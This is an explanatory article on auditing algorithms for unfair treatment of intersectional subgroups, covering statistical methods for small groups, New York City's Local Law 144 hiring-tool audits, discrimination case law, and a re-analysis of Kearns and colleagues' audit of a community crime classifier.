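A test gives only a yes or no for each group. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* extends Ferrara and colleagues' tests into a score called "significant excess", the distance between zero and the nearer end of the confidence interval for a group's gap. A gap of 20 points with a margin of ±8 has a significant excess of 12 points. The same gap with a margin of ±25 has none, because the interval includes zero. The overall score is the average across all groups.

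The paper applies this score to five datasets, including two on credit risk in Germany and Taiwan and one on public health insurance in the US (ACS Coverage).

| Dataset | Training records | Groups | Training records divided by groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 500 | 32 | 16 |
| Adult | 4,522 | 228 | 20 |
| Taiwan Credit | 15,000 | 285 | 53 |
| COMPAS | 2,483 | 35 | 71 |
| ACS Coverage | 25,000 | 71 | 352 |

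The last column measures how thinly the data are spread, but it understates the typical group size because groups overlap. In the Adult data, each person belongs to 15 conjunctions of the four protected attributes, so the average group has about 300 members, although some have only two.

For a model trained without a fairness constraint, the paper counts the groups with a statistically significant gap in the acceptance rate of truly positive people, after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The average count is 61 of 221 groups in Adult, 27 of 35 in COMPAS and 0.3 of 31 in German Credit. German Credit has only 500 test records, so its low count is weak evidence that the model is fair.

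The paper also introduces SAFER, a training method that mainly penalises disparities larger than chance would explain. It compares SAFER with other methods using only settings that at least halve the significant excess. SAFER has the lowest log loss, and so the best predictions by this measure, on all five datasets. On Adult it scores 0.383, against 0.411 for a method that penalises every observed disparity. On German Credit the two are almost level, at 0.535 and 0.536. If SAFER's significance threshold is removed on German Credit, a strong penalty removes gaps that may be noise but raises the log loss from about 0.53 to 0.69, which is what a model would score by giving everyone a 50% chance.

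The significant excess can also be zero even when there is real unfairness. If a small group is badly treated but has too few records to prove it, the group adds nothing to the score and SAFER does little to help it. As with the optimist's metric, having fewer records widens the intervals and lowers the score. The intervals also aren't corrected for multiple tests, so some fair groups will add to the score by chance.

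### Estimating small groups together

Another way to deal with small groups is to borrow information from similar ones. An estimate for Hispanic women over 80 can draw on data about other women over 80 and other Hispanic patients. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, build on a standard method from survey statistics that combines two figures:

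estimate = w × group's own rate + (1 − w) × rate predicted from other groups

The weight w is σ²/(σ² + v), where σ² is the variance of true rates around the predictions and v is the sampling variance of the group's own rate. If true rates typically differ from the predictions by 5 percentage points, then for rates near 50%, w is 0.09 for a group of 10, 0.5 for a group of 100 and 0.91 for a group of 1,000. If a group of 10 has an acceptance rate of 20% and the prediction is 50%, the combined estimate is about 47%.

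Herlihy and colleagues tested a related method by treating 73,988 hospital admissions as the whole population and repeatedly drawing samples of 5,000. For groups of 25 or fewer, the joint estimates were much closer to the truth than separate ones. The gain in certainty was smaller, with confidence intervals up to 20% narrower, equivalent to having about 56% more data. These intervals still contained the true value about as often as they should. For false negative rates, the intervals remained so wide that Herlihy and colleagues call the result inconclusive and warn against reading it as evidence of equal treatment.

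An organisation can also improve its estimates with data from others that use the same model. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) combines group averages and group sizes from several organisations, so they don't have to share individual records. The estimates improved even with data from one other organisation.

Kawano and colleagues also use a prediction for every record, such as an AI model's grade of each conversation, to adjust each group's rate before combining the groups. On two datasets where every true outcome was known, this gave more accurate estimates than treating groups separately, and the 95% intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. However, the groups were types of task and conversation, not groups of people.

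Joint estimation works to the extent that a group resembles the others whose data are used to estimate its rate, but auditors are often looking for an exception. In the toy example from the first section, race and sex taken separately predict an acceptance rate of 50% for Black women, but the true rate is 0%. If many groups differed this much from their predictions, σ² would be large and each group's own data would get more weight. But a single badly treated small group among hundreds of ordinary ones would barely affect σ², and its estimate would be close to theirs.

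All of these methods also assume that the records are a random sample, or that the auditor knows each record's chance of selection. Kawano and colleagues tested the effect of violating this assumption, using conversations in which people had rated a language model's responses. They sampled rejected responses at about twice the rate of the others, then analysed the data as if the sample were random. The resulting bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. An auditor whose records come mostly from complaints therefore cannot fix the problem by collecting more records in the same way.

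## How auditors choose which attributes to check

An auditor with enough computing time and enough records still has to decide which attributes to include. Removing an attribute shortens the list of subgroups, which can lower the worst unfairness score or leave it unchanged, but can never raise it. An organisation that picks its own attributes can therefore make its system look fairer by checking fewer of them. Himmelreich and colleagues regard this as a defect in a fairness measure, because dropping data on group identity shouldn't by itself improve a score.

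### Grounds for keeping or dropping an attribute

The attributes protected by law are the obvious place to start. The audited organisation didn't choose them, and a finding about a protected group can support a complaint or a lawsuit. But the law leaves out some attributes. The UK's Equality Act 2010 protects religion but not income or social class, so an auditor limited to the attributes it protects would never check whether a lender's model works badly for poorer applicants.

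Auditors sometimes check whatever attributes the dataset contains. In *Searching for Unfairness in Algorithms’ Outputs*, Davidson and Ravi audited a program that picks out unusual photographs of celebrities. They treated all 40 labels in the photo collection as groups, including "eye-glasses" and "chubby". Using existing data is cheap, and auditors cannot compare groups that they cannot identify. However, the audited organisation usually decides what to record. If a lender never asks about disability, auditors cannot use its records to check how it treats disabled people.

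Auditors can use evidence of past harm to identify groups that a general list would miss. Himmelreich and colleagues mention Hungarian Roma in the housing market, French people of Maghrebi (North African) descent in the labour market, and people of African descent in the criminal justice system of England and Wales. An audit of a French hiring tool that recorded only nationality would not distinguish French people of Maghrebi descent from other French citizens. However, researchers find harm where they look for it, so this approach leaves out groups that nobody has studied.

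Small numbers in some groups are a poor reason to drop a whole attribute. The auditor can withhold a verdict on combinations with too few people, mark them as untested, and still check the larger groups.

An audit is also more useful if people can recognise the group and act on the finding. Women over 60, for example, can tell that a finding concerns them. Davidson and Ravi's method searches for the unfairly treated group defined by the fewest attributes, since the simplest description indicates the most general form of unfairness. An expert then judges whether the disparity is acceptable. But choosing recognisable groups favours those that already have a name and perhaps an organisation to speak for them.

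### Adding circumstances to demographic attributes

Some useful attributes describe a situation instead of a person. Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026) used *CIFA*, a framework for auditing face analysis, to test models that classify faces as male or female. They recorded demographic attributes such as race and age, as well as visual conditions including lighting, image quality and accessories. On one photo collection, a model correctly classified 92.34% of all faces but only 65.91% of those with the combination of demographic and visual attributes on which it did worst.

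The smallest group that could produce 65.91% has 44 people, 29 of them classified correctly. The margin of error may therefore be as wide as ±14 points, and picking the lowest of many groups exaggerates the gap. Still, a group of 44 would hardly ever fall that far below 92% by chance. It is less clear how much the visual conditions contributed, because Aslam and colleagues give no accuracy for the worst purely demographic group. They also estimated lighting from image brightness, which could partly reflect skin tone.

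Circumstances have the practical advantage that an organisation can often change them, for example by improving the lighting or asking for a better photograph. But they also lengthen the list. Lighting and image quality had three levels each, and a conjunction can also leave either one out, so adding both to an audit multiplies the number of conjunctions by 4 × 4 = 16.

### What the law protects and what audit rules specify

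Discrimination law protects many more characteristics than audit rules mention.

| | Grounds protected by law | Attributes specified by audit rules |
|---|---|---|
| US | 8 in federal employment law | No federal list; sex and race or ethnicity under New York City's Local Law 144 |
| UK | 9 in the Equality Act 2010 | No list |
| EU | 6 in the treaty article on combating discrimination | No list, but providers of high-risk AI must examine their data for bias |

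The eight US grounds are race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age (from 40), disability and genetic information. Totals depend on which laws one includes, since US housing and credit laws add grounds such as family or marital status. Davidson and Ravi count thirteen protected statuses in the US and note that typically only two, sex at birth and citizenship, are binary. Even if every ground were binary, the lists in the table would produce 6,561 conjunctions for the US, 19,683 for the UK and 729 for the EU.

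When a law doesn't list the attributes to check, the organisation chooses them, although courts may still object to the result. The Equality Act requires public bodies to consider how their actions affect people with protected characteristics, but it doesn't prescribe an audit. In 2020, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty because the force never checked whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to look for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination, which in principle covers all the protected grounds, but it doesn't specify which combinations of them to check.

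### New York City's rule for hiring tools

Local Law 144 is much more specific. It bars employers and employment agencies from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool within the past year and a summary of the results is public. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. Its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out what the audit must contain.

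The rule takes its categories from the EEO-1, a form on which larger US employers report the composition of their workforce to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). The form has two sexes and seven categories of race or ethnicity: Hispanic or Latino; White; Black or African American; Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander; Asian; Native American or Alaska Native; and two or more races. The last six cover only people who are not Hispanic or Latino. Auditors must report on each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two:

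2 + 7 + (2 × 7) = 23 categories

An attribute with two values and one with seven produce 3 × 8 = 24 conjunctions, including the whole population. The city's rule therefore covers all of these except the whole population. The subgroups it misses are those defined by attributes it leaves out.

For each category, the auditor divides the selection rate by that of the most selected category to get an "impact ratio". Under the EEOC's four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb for spotting discrimination, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio.

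Auditors may leave out a category's impact ratio if the category makes up less than 2% of the data. They must explain why and still publish the number of applicants and the selection rate, so a reader can work out the missing ratio. DCWP's first worked example has 2,571 applicants, and four of its 23 categories fall below the 2% threshold of just over 51 people. One of them is Native American women, with 7 selected out of 17 and an impact ratio of 0.789. An auditor could therefore leave out the only impact ratio in the example that is below 0.8.

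The statistical case for leaving that ratio out is that selecting one more of the 17 women would have raised it to 0.90. Merging small categories doesn't solve the problem. Native American and Pacific Islander women together have a ratio of 0.86, which hides the low figure, and the merged group of 49 people is still below the minimum size.

The 2% threshold is also a share of the dataset, so it offers little protection against noise when the dataset is small. DCWP's second example has 168 applicants, so a category of four people is large enough to stay in the analysis. Three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men score above the median, which ties them with Hispanic men for the highest rate. In a slightly different dataset, those four men alone could have set the rate against which every other group is compared.

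### How the rule works in practice

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from July 2023, when the law took effect, to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, which covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. These low numbers don't prove that employers are breaking the law, because they have wide latitude to decide whether it applies to their tools.

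Of these audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of those low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, so auditing sex alone would have missed them. Nearly every audit covered only the categories that the law requires, which suggests that auditors tend to treat a legal minimum as the full list. Auditors often used the 2% exemption, frequently to leave out Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander and Native American or Alaska Native applicants.

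Gerchick and colleagues report that 96% of the 386 impact ratios in an earlier study, *Null Compliance* (2024), were above 0.8. The two results are compatible, although the earlier one seems more favourable, because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit has 20 ratios and each has an independent 4% chance of being low, 56% of audits will have at least one low ratio.

The published audits may also show less discrimination than average. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary of the earlier study, an audit with evidence of discrimination could attract lawsuits, so lawyers may advise a company that ignoring Local Law 144 is less risky than publishing. Enforcement has done little to make ignoring the law riskier. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called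 the city's enforcement "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews.

Gerchick and colleagues found audits with selection rates that didn't match the numbers beside them, and audits based on randomly generated scores. Even DCWP's first example has inconsistent tables. Its table by race lists 408 Hispanic applicants with 204 selected, while its table of combinations lists 395 with 172 selected. The 13 extra applicants in the first table cannot account for its 32 extra selections.

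### How courts and legislators have treated combinations

Concern about the number of groups that protected attributes can form when combined predates algorithmic auditing. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), five Black women sued the company over its seniority system, under which the newest workers were laid off first. This hit them especially hard because the company had hired no Black women at their plant before 1964. *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* (Hsu, Huang and Juba, 2024) reports that the evidence showed no discrimination against women in general, and that the court refused to let the plaintiffs sue specifically as Black women. The judge feared that combining existing protected classes would create a proliferation of new ones.

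On appeal in 1977, a higher court said it did not entirely accept this reasoning. In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), another federal appeals court accepted that an employer can discriminate against Black women without discriminating against Black men or white women. In *Judge v. Marsh* (1986), a federal trial court in Washington, DC, ruled that a plaintiff could combine at most two characteristics, out of concern that claims would otherwise be brought for ever smaller groups. A trial court's ruling does not bind other courts, and in 2024 California amended its civil rights laws to cover any combination of protected characteristics.

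Section 14 of Britain's Equality Act 2010 would let people claim direct discrimination because of a combination of two protected characteristics, but no more than two, chosen from seven of the Act's nine. The government decided in 2011 not to bring the section into force, and it still had not taken effect when Labour promised stronger protection against "dual discrimination" in its 2024 election manifesto.

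EU law has become more open to claims that combine protected grounds, at least on pay. In *Parris v. Trinity College Dublin* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice refused to find discrimination on a combination of age and sexual orientation where neither ground established it alone. Under that ruling, the toy example from the first section would not count as discrimination. The Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 recognises discrimination based on sex combined with any other protected "ground or grounds", and it gave member states until June 2026 to put this into national law.

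Limiting combinations to two attributes shortens an audit considerably. If section 14's seven characteristics were yes/no attributes, an auditor would have 98 groups to check (14 defined by one attribute and 84 by two), compared with 2,186 if any number of attributes could be combined. But the legal limit only restricts what people can sue over, and groups defined by three or more attributes may still be treated unfairly. Auditors can adopt the same limit to save work, provided they state this in the report.

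### Attributes that are missing or off limits

Even an attribute that the law requires may be missing from the records. In 83% of the New York audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by supposing that all x applicants with missing data belonged to the same group. That group's true selection rate then lies between

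known selected ÷ (known applicants + x) and (known selected + x) ÷ (known applicants + x)

DCWP's first example leaves out 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. If all of them were Native American women, that group's selection rate could be anywhere from 3% (7/267) to 96% (257/267). Across the audits that disclosed how much data was missing, 70% of impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under this assumption, which Gerchick and colleagues accept is unlikely in practice. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the others, the share fell to 28%.

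The source of New York's categories is now also in doubt. In July 2026, the EEOC (2026) proposed ending the annual reports on employees' race and sex, including the EEO-1. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, reports that the commissioners voted 2–1 and argued that the data are unnecessary for enforcing discrimination law. The EEOC also estimated that the reports cost employers almost $275 million a year. DCWP's rule defines a category as one that employers must report on the EEO-1, so if the proposal became final, the city would probably have to write its own list. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports a related plan to withdraw decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid unintentional discrimination in hiring.

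In the EU, the main obstacle is the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. These cover four of the six grounds in the treaty, because data about disability count as health data. The restriction does not cover sex or age, so these are the easiest attributes for a European auditor to check, whether or not the harm involves them.

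The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception for providers of high-risk systems, who may process special-category data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, and record why they needed them. The exception does not cover companies that only use a high-risk system. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending it to those companies and to AI systems outside the high-risk class. Under either version, someone still has to collect the data.

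### Objections to short lists and to long ones

Critics argue that checking only a short list of attributes hides the people who are treated worst. Gohar and Cheng report the philosopher Youjin Kong's warning that researchers who limit subgroups to those they can find efficiently may repeat the gerrymandering they set out to prevent. The warning applies to Kearns and colleagues' choice of two community-level race attributes. Gohar and Cheng conclude that the people affected should have a say in how fairness measures define groups.

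A short list can also increase unfairness if developers correct only for the attributes on it. Davidson and Ravi audited a program that had been modified to treat groups defined by a single attribute fairly. After the modification, the share of two-attribute combinations treated unfairly rose from 39% to 48%, and the share of three-attribute combinations rose from 49% to 64%. Many of these groups have no legal protection, since the attributes include wearing eyeglasses, but the same could happen with protected attributes.

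Kong objects to long lists for a different reason. In a 2022 paper, she argues that intersectionality, as Black feminist scholars developed it, is mainly about how systems of oppression such as racism and sexism work together. An audit that compares rates across every combination of attributes looks for differences between categories and may overlook what produces them. The auditor must also either keep splitting groups or stop at an arbitrary point.

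*DeGraffenreid* illustrates her point. Comparing layoff rates by race and sex would have exposed the disparity but not its cause, which was the company's earlier refusal to hire Black women. This is a good reason to investigate the history behind a disparity and to choose attributes with that history in mind, but a weaker reason to skip the comparison, since outsiders often discover disparities that way.

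### A procedure to follow and record

Emily Black and her co-authors gave the name "D-hacking" to the practice of selecting data or models until the fairness results look good. An auditor can guard against the equivalent with attributes by choosing them, and writing down the reasons, before looking at any outcomes:

1. List every characteristic that the law protects for this kind of decision in this place.
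2. Add attributes and circumstances that evidence or affected people connect with harm, and note the evidence.
3. For each attribute, record whether the data exist, how many people are missing from them, and whether the auditor may lawfully use them. Mark an attribute without usable data as "not checked".
4. Fix the categories and combinations, then count the groups and estimate the running time.
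5. Count the people in each group. Below a minimum size set in advance, publish the numbers but give no verdict.
6. If the list is too long, remove combinations before removing attributes.
7. Publish the full record, including everything left out and why.

The record for a New York employer whose tool scores video interviews might look like this invented example:

| Attribute | Decision | Reason |
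|---|---|---|
| Sex | Check | Local Law 144 requires it |
| Race or ethnicity (7 categories) | Check | Local Law 144 requires it |
| Age (under 40, 40 and over) | Check | Federal law protects workers from 40, and the employer has dates of birth |
| Lighting (good, poor) | Check alone and with race | Poor lighting may affect some skin tones more |
| Disability | Not checked | The employer has no data; it will offer applicants a voluntary survey |

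Sex, race and age, alone and in combination, produce 71 groups, not counting the whole population. Checking lighting alone and with race adds 16, bringing the total to 87. Combining lighting with every combination of the other three attributes would have brought the total to 215.

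## A brute-force audit by the racial composition of communities

Kearns and colleagues audited a classifier that predicts which US communities have a lot of violent crime. For this audit, they kept only two of 18 protected attributes, the percentages of white and Black residents. Because the data are public and the procedure is simple, outsiders can check much of the reasoning with arithmetic.

### The Communities and Crime data

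Each of the dataset's 1,994 records describes one US community, such as a town or city. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Communities and Crime* (2009), the data combine the 1990 census, a 1990 survey of police departments and the FBI's crime figures for 1995. The compilers included 122 attributes plausibly connected to crime, from family income to the number of police cars. They also recorded the number of murders, rapes, robberies and assaults per 100,000 residents.

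Kearns and colleagues turned that crime rate into a yes/no label by marking roughly the top 30% of communities as high-crime. A false positive is therefore a community outside the top 30% that the classifier marks as high-crime. Marking every community as low-crime would misclassify about 30% of them. Without any fairness constraint, the classifier misclassified about 12%.

The 18 protected attributes mostly concern race. They include the percentages of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents, the average incomes of different racial groups, and the racial make-up of the police force. A couple measure things related to race, such as the percentage of residents who don't speak English well. Kearns and colleagues chose the dataset mainly because it has many protected attributes and these are continuous, which allows a very large number of subgroups. They note that other attributes, such as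 those on gender, arguably deserve protection too.

The data have gaps that affect any audit. The police survey covered departments with at least 100 officers and a random sample of smaller ones, so the racial make-up of the police is missing for 1,675 communities, or 84%. An audit of groups based on those attributes would have to rely on the other 319 communities or on imputed values. The compilers also left out cities, many of them in the Midwest, in states that disagreed about how to count rapes.

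The compilers rescaled every attribute to run from 0 to 1, so the average community's scores of 0.18 for Black residents and 0.75 for white residents are positions on two separate scales, not percentages. The UCI Machine Learning Repository warns that values of different attributes cannot be meaningfully compared. An auditor who needs real percentages can use the repository's *Communities and Crime Unnormalized* (2011), which covers 2,215 communities.

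### Why Kearns and colleagues kept two attributes

Kearns and colleagues wanted to test their heuristic auditor, a fast search for badly treated groups that guides their fairness training. The search can miss the worst-treated group, which would make the trained classifier look fairer than it is. A brute-force audit on the same data could reveal the missed group, but they considered it tractable only with fewer attributes.

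Keeping two attributes also let them plot the result. A linear subgroup on two attributes has two weights, so a three-dimensional chart can show the weights on its horizontal axes and γ-unfairness as the height. Kearns and colleagues call this chart a "discrimination surface". If the classifier treated every group on the chart the same, the surface would be flat at zero.

Computing time alone did not require them to stop at two. The table below shows how long it would take to check the same kind of grid in every round of training up to round 1,301, the last one they plotted. The third column assumes a program that checks a million groups a second, and the fourth assumes one that checks a thousand.

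| Attributes | Groups per round | Fast program | Slow program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 0.5 seconds | 9 minutes |
| 3 | 8,000 | 10 seconds | 3 hours |
| 4 | 160,000 | 3.5 minutes | 2.4 days |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 69 minutes | 48 days |
| 6 | 64 million | 23 hours | 2.6 years |

Even the slow program could have handled three attributes in an afternoon, or four in 21 minutes if it audited only the eight rounds that appear in the charts. The chart limits the number of attributes more than computing time does, because it cannot show a third weight.

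Kearns and colleagues don't explain why they picked the percentages of Black and white residents. Of the four racial percentages, these two correlate most strongly with violent crime: 0.63 for Black residents and −0.68 for white residents, compared with 0.29 for Hispanic and 0.04 for Asian residents. But they overlap heavily. In a community with few Hispanic or Asian residents, the white and Black percentages add up to nearly 100%, so the second attribute adds little information to the first.

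*Communities and Crime Data Set*, the documentation for a statistics package, describes other researchers' analysis of the same data, which uses the percentages of Black and foreign-born residents as its two sensitive attributes. An audit of that pair could reveal unfairness towards immigrant communities that an audit of the white and Black percentages might miss.

### How the audit works

The audit uses the grid of 400 linear subgroups counted earlier. Each attribute's weight ranges from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and a community belongs to a subgroup if its weighted total is zero or more.

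Fixing the threshold at zero makes sense only if the program first centres the data by subtracting each attribute's average from its values. A positive value then means "more than in the average community". Centring is optional in the published code, but *Rich Subgroup Fairness* gives an example command for the communities data that switches it on.

The published results also imply that the attributes were centred. Without centring, no community has a negative score on either attribute, so two non-negative weights would put every community in the group, and two negative weights would leave out almost every community. Each case covers 100 of the 400 groups and gives a γ-unfairness of about zero. At most half of the groups could then have a high γ-unfairness, but Kearns and colleagues report that 61.25% did.

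For example, suppose the white weight is −0.5 and the Black weight is 0.5. A community that scores 0.60 for white residents is 0.15 below average, and if it scores 0.10 for Black residents, it is 0.08 below average. Its total is

(−0.5 × −0.15) + (0.5 × −0.08) = 0.035

so it belongs to the group. Kearns and colleagues describe such groups as predominantly or majority Black, but this community has fewer Black residents than average. Many of its residents may be Hispanic or Asian.

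The program then computes the γ-unfairness of false positive rates for each group.

### What the audit found

In the first round, before any fairness training, the highest score was 0.028, and 245 of the 400 groups scored above 0.02. Communities with more white and fewer Black residents had a higher false positive rate, meaning the classifier was more likely to wrongly mark them as high-crime. Kearns and colleagues subtract each group's rate from the overall rate. The average difference is −0.0242 for groups with a positive white weight and a negative Black weight, and 0.0247 for groups with the opposite signs.

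These two averages measure the same gap from opposite sides. Reversing the signs of both weights selects all the communities that were previously outside the group, except any exactly on the boundary. If one side has more false positives than the overall rate implies, the other has fewer by the same number, so their scores are equal in size and opposite in sign.

Surprisingly, Kearns and colleagues report fewer false positives in communities with more Black residents, and they don't explain why. Violent crime is more common in these communities, so a classifier that learns from such correlations would normally produce more false positives there. The size of the score doesn't depend on the direction of the gap, but the direction is worth recomputing from the public data before citing it.

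These groups differ from the earlier example, in which a score of 0.02 came from a 20-point gap in 10% of the population. The classifier was wrong about 12% of communities, and about 70% of communities are truly low-crime, so the overall false positive rate was at most 0.12 / 0.70 = 17%. No group's rate could be 20 points below that. Most of the groups are also much larger than 10%, because every boundary passes through the average community. For a group that contains half of the low-crime communities, or 35% of all communities, a score of 0.028 means a gap of 8 points.

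A single-attribute audit would probably have found this gap too. Only 180 of the 400 groups have one positive and one negative weight, so at least 65 of the 245 groups that scored above 0.02 must have two weights with the same sign or a weight of zero. A group with one weight of zero is defined by a single attribute, such as communities with more Black residents than average. The high scores are therefore likely to extend to these single-attribute groups, in which case the first classifier's unfairness was not gerrymandering.

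The classifier first overcorrected during training. By round 7, predominantly Black communities had the higher false positive rate, and by round 13 the gap had reversed again. The swings became smaller, and the surface was noticeably flatter by round 37. In round 1,301, no group on the grid scored above 0.0028, a tenth of the original maximum.

A flat surface does not show that a classifier is useful. A classifier that marks every community as low-crime has no false positives, so its surface would be perfectly flat even though it misses every high-crime community. In the experiments with all 18 attributes, reducing the unfairness found by the heuristic auditor from 0.026 to below 0.005 raised the error rate from 12% to 16%. In Kearns and colleagues' earlier experiments on the same data, removing the unfairness entirely raised the error rate to about 21%.

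### What the grid can miss

Because weights in the same ratio produce the same group, the 400 groups come from only 240 distinct directions. A full 21-by-21 grid, including both −1 and 1, has 441 pairs of weights but only 256 distinct directions. Since opposite directions give the same score, either grid covers only 128 ways of dividing the communities in two.

The figure of 61.25% also depends on the shape of the grid. Equal and opposite weights, such as 0.1 and −0.1, appear nine times with a positive white weight, while the ratio of 0.9 to −0.7 appears only once. The percentage therefore counts some groups repeatedly, and neighbouring groups contain almost the same communities. It measures how much of the chart one pattern covers, not how many separate problems the classifier has.

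A fixed threshold creates a larger gap in coverage, because every boundary passes through the average community and the audit cannot isolate communities with an unusually high percentage of Black residents. Suppose the classifier wrongly marks 90% of the low-crime communities in such a group, against 10% overall. If those communities are 3% of the dataset, the group's score is 0.03 × 0.80 = 0.024. On the grid, they would always be part of a much larger group, whose other members might have low enough rates to cancel the difference. Letting the threshold vary would fix this, and with two attributes it would take only a few seconds per round.

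### What the audit shows about the heuristic search

The final surface is some evidence that the heuristic auditor worked. If it had repeatedly missed a badly treated group, training would have left that group's score high, and the grid would probably have shown a peak. But the search was over only two weights, so this is little evidence of how well the same method searches over 18, where there are far more directions it could miss.

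The published figures suggest that, with all 18 attributes, the heuristic auditor missed a group slightly worse than the one it reported. Kearns and colleagues give the starting unfairness with 18 attributes as 0.026, but the grid found a two-attribute group with a score of 0.028. Any two-attribute group is also an 18-attribute group with 16 weights of zero, so the worst 18-attribute group must score at least 0.028 if both figures refer to the same unconstrained classifier. The difference is small, and a change in set-up between the two experiments could also explain it.

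The same relationship between the groups means that a clean result on two protected attributes does not establish fairness on all of them. AIF360, an open-source toolkit for detecting and reducing bias, includes a version of this audit. According to its demonstration, a classifier that is fair to every linear subgroup on all protected attributes must also pass on any two. But a flat surface for the white and Black percentages gives no direct information about communities with many Hispanic residents, low Black incomes or a mostly white police force.

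According to its documentation, AIF360 still uses steps of 0.1 by default and checks the first two protected attributes in the dataset unless the user names others. If an auditor keeps these defaults, the groups checked depend on the order of the columns and not on a deliberate choice.

The surface covers only false positives. A community that the classifier wrongly marks as low-crime might lose police support or funding but would not appear in this audit. According to AIF360, training a flexible classifier for equal false positive rates could make its false negative rates less equal, depending on the data. *GerryFair* provides code that can audit either rate, so checking both would take little extra work.

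### Results on the training data

Kearns and colleagues trained and audited the classifier on the same 1,994 communities, which they treated as the whole population. This was reasonable because they were studying how the algorithm behaves, but it means the scores are limited evidence about other communities or later years.

Sampling error matters much more for the final result than for the first. If the overall false positive rate is 10%, a group with half of the low-crime communities has a margin of error of about ±0.0055 in its score. The initial maximum of 0.028 is five times that, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The final maximum of 0.0028 is only half the margin. On a new sample of communities, even a perfectly fair classifier could easily have a group above 0.0028. Training also fitted the classifier to these communities, so its scores on others would probably be higher.

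### Communities are not people

Each record in this audit is a community, not a person. The false positive rate for a "majority-Black" group is therefore the percentage of low-crime communities in that group that the classifier misclassified.

The difference can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two towns, and all the applicants are Black or white.

| Applications accepted | Black applicants | White applicants | All applicants |
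|---|---|---|---|
| Northtown | 300 of 600 (50%) | 340 of 400 (85%) | 640 of 1,000 (64%) |
| Southtown | 20 of 200 (10%) | 560 of 800 (70%) | 580 of 1,000 (58%) |
| Both towns | 320 of 800 (40%) | 900 of 1,200 (75%) | 1,220 of 2,000 (61%) |

The acceptance rate for Black applicants is 35 points lower than for white applicants, and it is lower in both towns. An auditor who sees only the last column would instead report that the town with more Black applicants has an acceptance rate 6 points higher than the other town's.

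Statisticians call this mistake the ecological fallacy. The sociologist W. S. Robinson described it in 1950, using the 1930 US census. States with more immigrants had less illiteracy (a correlation of −0.53), yet immigrants themselves were slightly more likely to be illiterate (a correlation of 0.12). Immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate.

Area data still put some limits on individual rates. In Northtown, 640 people were accepted and only 400 applicants were white, so the lender must have accepted at least 240 Black applicants. In Southtown, it could have accepted anywhere from 0 to 200. Across both towns, the acceptance rate for Black applicants could therefore be anything from 30% to 100%. The range is much narrower where nearly all applicants belong to one group. If 950 of Northtown's 1,000 applicants had been Black, their acceptance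 rate would have to be between 62% and 67%.

Analysts in US voting-rights cases face the same problem. They need to know whether racial groups vote differently, but ballots are secret, so they have to use statistical methods to infer how each group voted (MGGG Redistricting Lab, 2017). These methods need assumptions, for example that Black voters behave similarly in different precincts. A similar assumption would fail in the lending example, where the acceptance rate for Black applicants is 50% in one town and 10% in the other.

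The result also depends on where the boundaries lie. If the same 2,000 applicants lived in one entirely Black town and one entirely white town, the towns' acceptance rates would be 40% and 75%. The area gap would change from 6 points in favour of the town with more Black applicants to 35 points against it, without any change in the lender's decisions. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem. Fowler's *Race, space, and the geography of representation* discusses it in connection with gerrymandering, where the people drawing the boundaries may have an interest in the result.

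### When the decision is about a place

Unlike the lender, the crime classifier makes one decision for a whole community. If a police force used it to decide where to send patrols, the same decision would apply to everyone in a community. An auditor could therefore calculate how the classifier treated each racial group, rather than infer it, by multiplying each community's decision by the number of residents in that group.

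The 2018 audit instead gave every community equal weight, regardless of population, which can also reverse the result. Suppose there are ten low-crime communities whose residents are all Black or white. Five are 60% Black. One of these is a city of 200,000, which the classifier wrongly marks as high-crime, and the other four are towns of 10,000, which it classifies correctly. The remaining five communities are towns of 10,000 that are 10% Black, and the classifier wrongly marks two of them as high-crime.

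The false positive rate by community is 20% for majority-Black places and 40% for mostly white ones. But 82% of Black residents (122,000 of 149,000) live in a wrongly marked community, compared with 70% of white residents (98,000 of 141,000). Kearns and colleagues' finding that whiter communities had more false positives is therefore compatible with Black residents being more exposed to them. An auditor could use the unnormalised data to check whether they were.

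### Auditing prices by neighbourhood

Auditors often use the racial composition of an area because they lack data on each customer's race. Many companies don't record it, and those that do rarely publish it. But the census publishes the racial make-up of every neighbourhood in the US, so outsiders can collect prices by address and compare areas without individual records or the company's cooperation.

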